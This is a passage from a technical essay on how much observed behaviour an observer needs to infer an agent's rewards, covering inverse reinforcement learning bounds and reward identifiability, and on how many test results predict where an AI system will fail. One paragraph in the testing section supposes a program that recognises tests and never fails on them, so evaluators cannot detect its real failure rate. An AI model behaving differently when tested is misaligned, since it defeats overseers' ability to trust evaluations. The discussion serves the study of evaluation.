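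*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) sets an easier goal, finding one reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. It proves that in some environments with n states (possible situations), the observer needs on the order of n log n samples. Each sample is one step of a trajectory and shows which state followed which. The observer already knows the expert's policy and uses the samples to learn how the environment responds to actions.

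Their proof turns the task into a guessing game. They construct N environments that look nearly identical, each with a reward function that works there and in none of the others. To find a working reward, the observer has to work out which environment it is in. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log N,

where I is the average amount of information that the samples provide about which environment is the real one.

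In the simplest version of the construction, 100 states give 100 environments, so log N is about 4.6. The error can fall below 50% only if I exceeds half of log N, minus log 2, which is about 1.6. The environments are so similar that each step adds at most 0.035 to I, so the observer needs at least 47 steps. With 1,000 states, it needs about 810. This limit applies to every algorithm because it comes from the information in the data.

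Real methods can need far more than 47 steps for 100 states. Komanduru and Honorio simulated a problem with seven states in which the best action was only slightly better than the others. A version of their bound that accounts for this margin gives about 370 steps. With about that many steps or fewer, each of the five methods they tested found a working reward less than half the time, and the methods improved only with many more steps.

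Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much larger bound for estimating the whole set of compatible rewards. If the environment responds in the same way at every step, the observer needs on average at least

(H² S A / 512ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples in the hardest environments. S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For every reward function in the true set, the estimated set must contain one that differs from it by at most ε in every state and for every action, and the same must hold in reverse. When S is large, the requirement grows with the square of the number of states, in proportion to the number of actions, and as one over the squared error.

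Here, a sample is a query in which the observer picks any state and action, then learns which state comes next and what the expert would do in the state it picked. The main bound again assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it too measures how hard it is to learn about the environment.

The S² comes from environments in which an action can lead to almost any state with nearly equal probability. The compatible rewards depend on which states are slightly more likely. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The observer has to detect about S such small differences for each of the S × A combinations of state and action.

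With 100 states, four actions, tasks of 50 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 4.4 million queries. Metelli and colleagues also prove that querying every combination equally often is enough, and that this method matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. In this example, those factors are so large that the method's upper bound is about a trillion queries.

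Learning the expert's policy takes far fewer queries. If the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time, one query per state reveals it completely, so 100 queries are enough for 100 states. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the observer has to find every action the expert ever takes, because an optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions. The lower bound is about 1,100 queries when the rarest of these actions has a probability of 10%, and about 11,500 when its probability is 1%.

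Poiani, Curti and colleagues showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) that also observing less skilled agents can narrow the set of compatible rewards. Suppose a racing team knows that a junior driver is at most two seconds a lap slower than its best driver. If the junior takes a different line through one corner, that line can't lose more than two seconds, which rules out any reward function that penalises it more heavily. But Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating this smaller set is statistically harder than estimating the set for a single expert.

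A more recent approach uses a fixed rule to pick one reward from the set, then measures how accurately an observer can estimate it. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues do this for a noisily rational expert observed over one long trajectory. They estimate the expert's action probabilities, as in behaviour cloning, then calculate the reward from them. They prove how the error depends on the trajectory's length and the policy's complexity. The reward picked by the rule may not be the one the agent pursues.

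### Why people seem to need so much less

Baker and colleagues' participants were willing to predict an alien's next route after watching one to four paths, far fewer than 4.4 million queries. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks rather than from human cleverness. The participants could see the maze, so they needed none of the samples that an observer in Metelli and colleagues' setting uses to learn how the environment works. Even an observer who couldn't see the walls would need fewer samples in a maze than in the environments used to derive the bound, because each move always leads to the same square, so one try is enough to learn its result. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, 400 tries would cover every move from every square.

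People were also solving a smaller problem, because they only had to choose between two routes, whereas Metelli and colleagues require accurate rewards in every state. And one to four paths is how much evidence people had when they made their judgements, not how much they would have needed to be right 95% of the time.

A worst-case bound can stay well above a handful of observations even when the list of candidates is short. With three candidate policies, the calculation that gave 170 flights still gives about 40, because the bound has to cover candidates that act alike in nearly every flight and differ only in a rare emergency. By contrast, the goals in Baker and colleagues' mazes usually led to different routes within a few steps, so one path could be enough to tell the goals apart.

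Priors can close much of the remaining gap, as they did for the chess programs that model a new player from about 20 games instead of 5,000. The statistical papers usually build in prior knowledge as structure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as distance from the pad, speed and fuel use. The observer knows how the environment works and has to learn only the d weights. If the expert is noisily rational and the environment's responses aren't random, the average mismatch between the predicted and actual distributions of trajectories approaches

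d / 2n

as the number of trajectories n grows. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured how quickly an observer can tell two policies apart. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula and can even be infinite.

With eight unknown weights and 200 flights, the average mismatch is about 0.02. A mismatch of that size guarantees that the predicted probability of any event in a flight, such as a crash, is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The formula is accurate only when n is large enough, and how large depends on the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a rate faster than d/n.

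Behaviour cloning can achieve the same rate if the policy itself has a simple form with d parameters. As with goals and scripts, the better method therefore depends on whether the agent's goal or its behaviour is easier to describe. A pilot who weighs fuel against speed may have a complicated policy but only a few weights in their reward function, which favours inverse reinforcement learning. Cloning is the better choice for a simple routine that isn't optimal for any reward function the observer considers.

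## When does watching more behaviour stop helping?

In the sample bounds for imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, the observer's error shrinks with more observations, but those bounds apply to the environment where the observer watched the agent. If the environment changes, part of the error can remain no matter how long the observer watched.

Suppose a courier can reach an office through a lit corridor, which takes 4 steps, or a dark one, which takes 6. The courier always chooses the route with the higher total reward. One possible reward function subtracts 1 point per step, and another also subtracts 5 points for using the dark corridor. Builders then add a detour that lengthens the lit route to 8 steps.

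| Reward function | Route before the building work | Route after |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | Lit (−4 against −6) | Dark (−6 against −8) |
| Steps and darkness | Lit (−4 against −11) | Lit (−8 against −11) |

Before the work, both reward functions predict with certainty that the agent will take the lit corridor. Every trip has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million trips would leave the odds between the two unchanged. Statisticians say the reward function is not identifiable from these data.

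A courier that makes mistakes can be harder to imitate, but it reveals more, because how often it takes the other route shows how much worse it considers that route. If the courier is noisily rational with β = 1, it takes the dark corridor on about 12% of trips when it cares only about steps, and on fewer than 0.1% when it also dislikes the dark. An observer who knows β would need about 10 trips on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 for the correct explanation if the courier cares only about steps, and about 40 if it also dislikes the dark.

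### Reward functions that no amount of watching can separate

Some reward functions produce identical behaviour even in a noisy agent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which ones, assuming unlimited data. One way to get from one such reward function to another is potential shaping:

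R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, as long as it is zero where the task ends. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, once for each step it has to wait.

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), because each situation after the start contributes Φ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started. For example, suppose there is no discounting and a maze-runner gets an extra point for every square it moves closer to the exit and loses one for every square it moves away. A runner who starts 10 squares from the exit gains 10 extra points by any route that gets there, so the best route stays the same.

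Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so this ambiguity alone wouldn't mislead an observer predicting behaviour in a new one. But a change to the reward that preserves each action's average reward only in the original environment does mislead the observer. Suppose a walker who steps on a patch of ice slides left half the time and right half the time. A walker who doesn't care which way it slides behaves just like one who gains 10 points for sliding left and loses 10 for sliding right, because stepping on the ice is worth zero on average to both. If the ice tilts so that 90% of slides go left, the step is still worth zero to the first walker but is worth 8 points on average to the second.

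Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one. Then, for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's result. An observer can avoid this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the situation and the action, but then shaping causes a similar one. The observer has to average the term γΦ(s′) over the results it saw in the old environment, and that average is wrong in the new one.

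If the agent never makes mistakes, the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much, so even more reward functions fit its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models of rationality, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the learned reward only in the environment where it observed the agent.

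The ambiguity also remains if the agent discounts the future non-exponentially, as people seem to when they give extra weight to immediate rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a modified form of shaping still leaves a noisily rational agent's behaviour unchanged. The modification depends on whether the agent foresees that its own preferences will shift.

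### How a wrong assumption about rationality misleads

An observer who is wrong about how an agent turns rewards into actions can grow more confident of a wrong answer as data accumulate.

Say an agent chooses between two equally distant food stalls, A and B. It values A's food 4 points more, but it is quite erratic, with β = 0.25, so it goes to A 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 1 would infer from the same 73% that the agent values A's food only 1 point more. The observer's 95% confidence interval extends about 0.44 points either side of 1 after 100 choices and about 0.04 points after 10,000, but neither interval includes the true value of 4.

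The observer keeps predicting correctly as long as nothing moves. But if stall A moves two steps further away, and each step loses the agent 1 point, the agent will go there 62% of the time while the observer will predict 27%.

In this example, watching the agent at both distances would correct the mistake, because the observer could work out β from the size of the drop from 73% to 62%. The mistake is much harder to correct when the observer doesn't know what form the agent's irrationality takes. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is wrong about how to do it. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that when a program tries to learn both an agent's rewards and its way of choosing from the same behaviour, some absurd explanations will always fit. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule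 them out.

Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error in their assumptions, but that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. With shaping, for example, the added terms cancel only if the observer uses the agent's own discount factor, and since Φ can be arbitrarily large, a small mismatch can leave a large remainder. This is a worst case, and it measures error in the reward, not in the predictions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones.

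### A limit that holds even when the observer knows the goal

Bellot and colleagues show that uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can limit prediction in the same way. In their main results, the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and sees how well each decision works out, but doesn't know how the agent expects the world to work after a change.

A structural causal model represents the agent's world model as a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates it from other variables and from hidden random factors. The variables include the agent's decision, the information it has, and a utility Y between 0 and 1. The agent only has to act as if it calculated the expected utility of each decision from this model and chose the decision with the highest. It doesn't need to contain anything that looks like the model.

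An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows each decision there. Many world models can meet this condition. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision is worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

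#### The theorem

The first theorem covers changes that fix some variables Z at a value z, such as a drug that holds every patient's blood pressure at one level. For each decision d, and for an agent that has seen information c, let

- m = P_d(c, z), the probability in the original environment of seeing c together with Z = z
- u = 1 − P_d(z), the probability that Z had some other value
- y = E_d[Y | c, z], the average utility when c and Z = z occurred together.

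The lowest and highest expected utilities that a grounded agent could assign to d after the change are then

low(d) = ym / (m + u) and high(d) = (ym + u) / (m + u).

The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if some other decision d has

low(d) > high(d\*).

The observer has seen what happens when Z naturally has the value z, but not what would have happened in the remaining cases if something had forced Z to that value. In those cases, the agent may expect anything from complete failure to complete success. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if it loses to an alternative even when the agent expects the best from the decision and the worst from the alternative.

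#### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and has learned exactly how well each one works. In the original population, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at that level.

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
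|---|---|---|
| Observed, all patients | 40% | 60% |
| Observed, patients already at that level | 50% | 100% |
| With the second drug, under world model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under world model B | 80% | 40% |
| With the second drug, full range the data allow | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

Models A and B both reproduce the observations exactly but recommend opposite treatments, so the system may not choose treatment 1, even though it looks better in both rows. This is possible because a hidden factor, such as a patient's general fitness, may affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. Patients who already had a given blood pressure may therefore differ from patients whose blood pressure the drug brings to that level.

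The theorem compares the ends of the ranges. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Ruling out a treatment would require one of these numbers to be above zero. The observations raise these lower bounds a little, since either could have been −1 without them.

More data wouldn't help an observer tell which world model the system uses. The percentages in the example are already exact, as if the observer had watched infinitely many patients, and a larger sample would only bring an observer's estimates closer to them.

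The observer would do better if the new situation were more familiar. If more than two thirds of the original patients had been at that level, and the success rates among patients at that level were the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0. If 90% of the original patients had been at that level, treatment 1 would succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%.

Vaguer changes make prediction harder. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever it saw before. In another version of the example, the system moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have blood pressure at that level, for unspecified reasons. The lower limits they derive for the two advantages are then −0.55 and −1, although the true limits may be tighter.

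#### Competence and optimality

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, meaning grounded, and that it always picks the decision it expects to be best. Relaxing these assumptions makes prediction harder. If the agent's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, the limits in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent notices only differences in utility larger than some amount λ, the gap between low(d) and high(d\*) must exceed λ instead of zero.

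The agent may also pursue something slightly different from the utility in the data. Suppose that when an outcome is good by the observer's measure, it is also good by the agent's at least 90% of the time. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between the two measures, both limits fall to −1 and the data are useless.

There is some support for assuming competence. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The model becomes more accurate as the agent achieves longer sequences of goals or fails less often. But it describes the environment where the agent achieves its goals, so it doesn't determine what the agent would expect after a change like the second drug.

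The observer also needs to have seen the results of each possible decision. A system that always gave treatment 1 would leave no record of how treatment 0 works.

The most reasonable objection to the theorem is that it treats every world model that fits the data as possible, however contrived. A doctor might know that fitness has little to do with how these treatments work, and could then predict treatment 1 with some confidence. Bellot and colleagues agree that such knowledge tightens the bounds, and give an example in which knowing about one more variable does so. But the knowledge has to come from a source other than the behaviour, such as medical research or an examination of the system's internal workings.

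### Watching the agent in other environments

In the courier example, the observer can tell which reward function is right by watching a single trip after the building work has lengthened the lit corridor to 8 steps. Data from additional environments can also help the observer infer an agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds get tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments and the observer has data from all of them. If one of these is a clinic where everyone takes the second drug, the observer knows exactly how well the agent expects each treatment to work there.

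Earlier work found that observing a noisily rational agent in two environments can be enough to identify its reward up to a constant, if the environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. Demonstrations are often expensive, so it matters which environments the observer chooses. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer decide which environment the agent performs in next.

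Their method, like Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In any one environment, only some combinations of these weights affect the agent's behaviour, and demonstrations there carry information only about those combinations.

The method starts with a warm-up, in which the observer cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. In the active phase that follows, it uses this estimate to calculate how strongly behaviour in each environment depends on the combinations it still knows least about. It requests the next demonstration in the environment where this dependence is strongest, updates its estimate and repeats the process.

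Villin and colleagues measure success by planning with the inferred reward in an environment and calculating how much worse the resulting policy scores than the agent's own. This loss is also a measure of prediction, because for a noisily rational agent it is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual trajectories. After N demonstrations in total, they prove that the largest loss in any of the available environments is at most of the order of

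d\* d_U / N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments can reveal between them, and d\* is a similar quantity that allows for randomness in the environment. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For an observer who simply keeps cycling, their analysis gives a bound that grows with the number of environments, since many of the demonstrations may be redundant. The guarantee requires that the warm-up takes up no more than half the demonstrations and that the observer doesn't take too many from one environment at a time.

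#### How many demonstrations it saves

In one experiment, the agent moved through 100 small mazes with the same three goals but different walls. Choosing mazes actively from the start, with no warm-up, took 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through them reached with 100. The full two-phase method took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without a warm-up, so the warm-up seems mostly wasted in practice, even though the proof requires it. Choosing all the mazes in advance, without observing any behaviour, did worse than cycling.

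The active method often picked mazes with no solution. When the agent can't reach any goal, it wanders evenly, so the observer learns that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

The other experiment used randomly generated environments, ten for training and 1,000 new ones for testing. Every training environment in the "even" sets differed from the others to a similar degree, while the "uneven" sets included some that were nearly redundant and others that were very unusual. The table shows the worst loss over the new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

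| Method | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the even sets, nearly all the improvement came from seeing more than one environment, and choosing which ones to see added little. Choice mattered more in the uneven sets. Inverse reinforcement learning in a single environment did worse than cloning, even though its main appeal is that the rewards it infers are supposed to carry over to new environments. An observer restricted to one environment may therefore do better to copy the behaviour than to infer the rewards behind it.

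These were small simulated problems with at most 49 situations, and the agents fitted the method's assumptions exactly. Nobody has yet shown a fivefold saving with people or with large learned policies.

#### When the observer has only one environment

Often the observer can watch the agent in only one environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who has demonstrations from one environment but only records of how the new environment responds to actions. They show that estimating the reward and planning in the new environment together, rather than one after the other, stops some of the errors in the reward estimate from carrying over into the plan.

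A test in a simulator of sepsis treatment used 2,500 demonstration episodes and 25,000 episodes from the new environment. The joint method reduced the squared error in the estimated value of actions from 5.41 to 3.17. The treatment policy barely improved; its shortfall from the best possible score fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

This makes better use of limited data but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Before using either method, the observer has to pick one of the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Hao and colleagues do this by fixing the reward for giving no treatment. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer, and its accuracy in the new environment depends on which reward function the observer picked.

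Another approach is to keep all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour and compromise between them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose whatever has the best worst-case performance across these functions. This is a good way to choose a safe action but a poor way to predict what the agent will do, because the agent is not trying to satisfy every reward function it might have had. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* averages over the reward functions instead. The average depends on how the observer weights them, and equal weights favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. The paper derives weights that avoid this bias. The average is still a best guess based on a prior, and further demonstrations in the same environment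 can't show whether it is right.

### What stays ambiguous

Even an observer with many environments learns only about the parts of the reward that affect behaviour in at least one of them. If the lit corridor is the shorter one in every available building, a courier who never makes mistakes will never reveal whether it dislikes the dark. For new environments, Villin and colleagues add a second term to their bound, covering the parts of the reward that matter there but aren't revealed in any available environment. Only finding different environments can reduce this term, however many demonstrations the observer has.

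Mistaken assumptions about rationality also leave a permanent error. Villin and colleagues write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias," but they prove a limit on its size. If the observer assumes the wrong value of β, which sets the level of noise, the extra loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β, as long as that error is fairly small. A 10% error adds at most 1% of some constant, and a 20% error at most 4%. This bound is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors, but it covers only agents whose behaviour some nearby reward function would explain in every environment.

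A learned policy may not meet that condition. Suppose the courier is a robot that learned a fixed series of turns in one building. In a building with a different layout, it might walk into a wall and stay there. An observer who assumes the robot is still pursuing its goal competently would have to conclude that it likes standing by the wall, and would carry that mistake into predictions for the next building.

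## How many test results predict where a new AI system will succeed or fail?

People can test an AI system by giving it tasks and marking the results, without working out what it is trying to do. Suppose a law firm is considering a program that summarises contracts. The firm may want to know how often the program makes a serious mistake, or whether it will make one on a contract that has just arrived. Marking a hundred summaries is enough to estimate the overall rate roughly, but does little on its own to show whether the new contract is more likely than others to cause a mistake.

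### Estimating a success rate

If the program succeeds on a share q of all contracts and the firm tests it on n of them, picked at random, the success rate the firm observes has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q) / n).

With q near 50% and 100 tests, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points on either side of the observed rate. Halving the interval takes four times as many tests. The firm therefore needs about 400 tests to get within 5 points and about 9,600 to get within 1.

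A firm that can't tolerate mistakes cares more about ruling out rare failures. If the program fails on 1% of contracts, it will pass n random tests in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the firm needs 299 successes in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1%. In general, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate the firm wants to rule out.

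| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A hundred successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, or 473 if the firm decides in advance to allow one failure.

These numbers assume that the tests are a random sample of the contracts the program will later be used on. If the firm tests only short contracts, it learns little about long ones, and it learns hardly more from 299 near-copies of one contract than from a single test.

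The assumption can fail if the system recognises tests, even when the test contracts are typical. Suppose the program fails on some ordinary contracts but never on one it recognises as a test. If it recognises every test, no number of successes will reveal the problem, just as unlimited observation of an agent in one environment may not settle how it will behave in another. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the failure rate in testing is a tenth of the real one, so the firm needs 2,995 successes instead of 299 to rule out a real rate of 1%. The firm won't know what share of its tests the program recognises, so it can't make this correction.

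### Estimating rare successes

Safety testers often want to know whether an AI agent can do something dangerous, even if it rarely succeeds. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that if an agent succeeds with probability p, a tester needs 1/p attempts on average to see one success. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could therefore require a thousand long and expensive runs.

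They examined two shortcuts that Phuong and colleagues had proposed. One splits a task into milestones, starts the agent from each milestone and multiplies the success rates. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing each of three stages, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.1%, but the tester will see it complete each stage about once in ten attempts.

Højmark and colleagues compared this estimate with 100 full runs on each of ten tasks. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were consistent with the full runs on nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in real use, the estimates were too low, and their confidence intervals excluded the measured rate on seven tasks. Agents can succeed while skipping milestones or passing them in a different order.

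In the other shortcut, the agent lists several possible actions at each step, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first that would help. If that action is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the expert picks the top action, so an agent that could complete a ten-step task without help would get an estimate of at most 0.1%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a capable agent look safe.

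### One success and reliable success

A high success rate on single attempts can hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% under a strict measure that required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants. All five scored 100% under a lenient version that required only one success. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

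A model that answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try might always fail the same 3%, in which case a user could learn to avoid them. Or it might have a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. It would then get four tries in a row right 89% of the time and a hundred in a row only 5% of the time, and a list of hard questions would not help the user. The leading models' perfect lenient scores suggest that they mostly failed at things they could sometimes do.

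Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a random sample and these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. An observer could still learn from the pattern of failures, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. If the contract program has a similar weakness, the firm might do well to check the program's summaries of scanned pages first.

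### Ability and difficulty

To predict the result on a particular task, an observer needs information about the task as well as the system. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, places both on one scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ))).

θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the difficulty of the question, or item. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. α is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability changes as ability moves above or below difficulty.

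If α is 1, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 0 and a 12% chance on an item with a difficulty of 3. If α is 2, the chances are 88% and 2%. An observer who knew only the system's average chance on the two items when α is 1, about 42%, would forecast that same chance for each item.

An observer learns most about a system's ability from items that the system has an even chance of getting right. Each item adds α²p(1 − p) to the Fisher information, where p is the system's chance of getting the item right and α measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. The standard error of an unbiased ability estimate is at least one over the square root of the total information. With α = 1, an item with an even chance adds 0.25, while an item that the system gets right 95% of the time adds about a fifth as much. With 16 even-chance items, the standard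 error is at least 0.5. An observer whose estimate is off by 0.5 would predict 38% or 62% for an item on which the true chance is 50%. With 100 such items, the standard error can fall to 0.2, and an error of that size would change the prediction to 45% or 55%.

A single ability score may be too simple. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* reports evidence that language models have two distinct planning abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a general ability that affects every test item and adds more specialised ones. Its program chooses items for each new model one at a time, based on the model's answers so far, then predicts the model's average score on 112 tasks it has not attempted. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 items and less than 6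 after 128, so using eight times as many items made only a small difference.

These were predictions of averages, which are much easier to predict than individual answers because errors on different items partly cancel out. Besides the 16 tests, the predictions in each trial drew on about six million marked answers from 55 earlier models, which had answered all 109,564 items, including those in the 112 tasks. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

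The amount of text processed can be a better measure of testing effort than the number of test items, because some items take 60 times as much text to run as others. When Krumdick and colleagues favoured items that take less text, they reached an average error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, instead of 141,000.

### A hundred tests and an assessor

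Basic item response theory can't predict the result on a contract that no system has summarised, because it estimates an item's difficulty from other systems' results on that item. An assessor is a separate model that uses features of a task, such as its wording, to predict whether an AI system will succeed on it. An assessor normally learns from thousands of marked answers by the system it will predict, so each new system requires new marked answers and new training.

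*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) tried to avoid this by training one general assessor on results from many earlier models. Each model first answers the same small set of reference questions. The assessor receives a record of which ones the model got right, along with a numerical summary of a new question, and predicts whether the model will answer the new question correctly. The assessor's predictions stopped improving at around 100 reference questions.

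The researchers tested the method on two collections of results. One came from HELM-Lite, a public set of evaluations that covered 30 language models from many companies. They created the other by giving 14 OpenAI models 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets. All four test models in the second collection were versions of GPT-4, while the assessor had trained only on models from earlier generations.

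| | HELM-Lite | Reasoning datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models used for training | 18 | 8 |
| Training questions for each | 2,400 | 21,016 |
| Marked answers from earlier models | 43,200 | 168,128 |
| Marked answers from the new model | 100 | 100 |
| Answers that a separate assessor for the new model would use | 3,000 | 26,270 |

The hundred tests in the title therefore depend on at least tens of thousands of results from earlier models. Someone who already has those results can make good predictions for the next model with little extra testing, but a person with only a hundred marked answers cannot expect predictions as good.

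When the new questions came from the same mixture as the training questions, the general assessor did only slightly worse than an assessor built for the new model alone. It also nearly always matched or beat two simpler methods, one that learned only from the new model's hundred answers and one that pooled the earlier models' results without using the new model's answers. The measure was again AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

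Pacchiardi and colleagues also compared six ways of picking informative reference questions with picking them at random. Random sets did about as well overall, and where results differed, random and informed selection each won about equally often. This doesn't contradict the value of choosing questions adaptively, because every model in this comparison answered the same fixed set.

The predictions got worse when the new questions came from datasets unlike those used in training. In four of the seven such tests, at least one of the simpler methods beat the general assessor. Even assessors built for a single model from thousands of its answers sometimes did poorly. When arithmetic was kept out of the training data, an assessor with random reference questions scored an AUC below 0.4, worse than guessing. For the law firm, a hundred tests might be enough to predict mistakes on familiar kinds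 of contract but not on a kind missing from the earlier results.

### Describing what a task demands

Later assessors have used better descriptions of the task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026), a language model rates each question on 18 scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A nineteenth number describes how hard the answer is to guess. A simple classifier then learns to predict one system's successes and failures from these numbers.

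The researchers built assessors for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared the ratings with two other ways of representing a question.

| What the assessor used | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
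| An average of word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings had no advantage over the full text, but their predictions worsened less as the questions became less familiar. The decline varied between systems. The AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model.

AUC measures only ranking. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, an assessor that gives every success a probability of 0.51 and every failure 0.49 has a perfect AUC, although its probabilities are far too close to 0.5. The assessors that used ratings were also well calibrated. When they predicted an 80% chance of success, for example, the AI system succeeded about 80% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

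This is good evidence that an observer can predict individual results, but each assessor for familiar tasks learned from about 14,500 marked answers by the system it predicted. An observer with a hundred answers would have to learn from other systems' answers too, as the general assessor did.

### Agents that work in many steps

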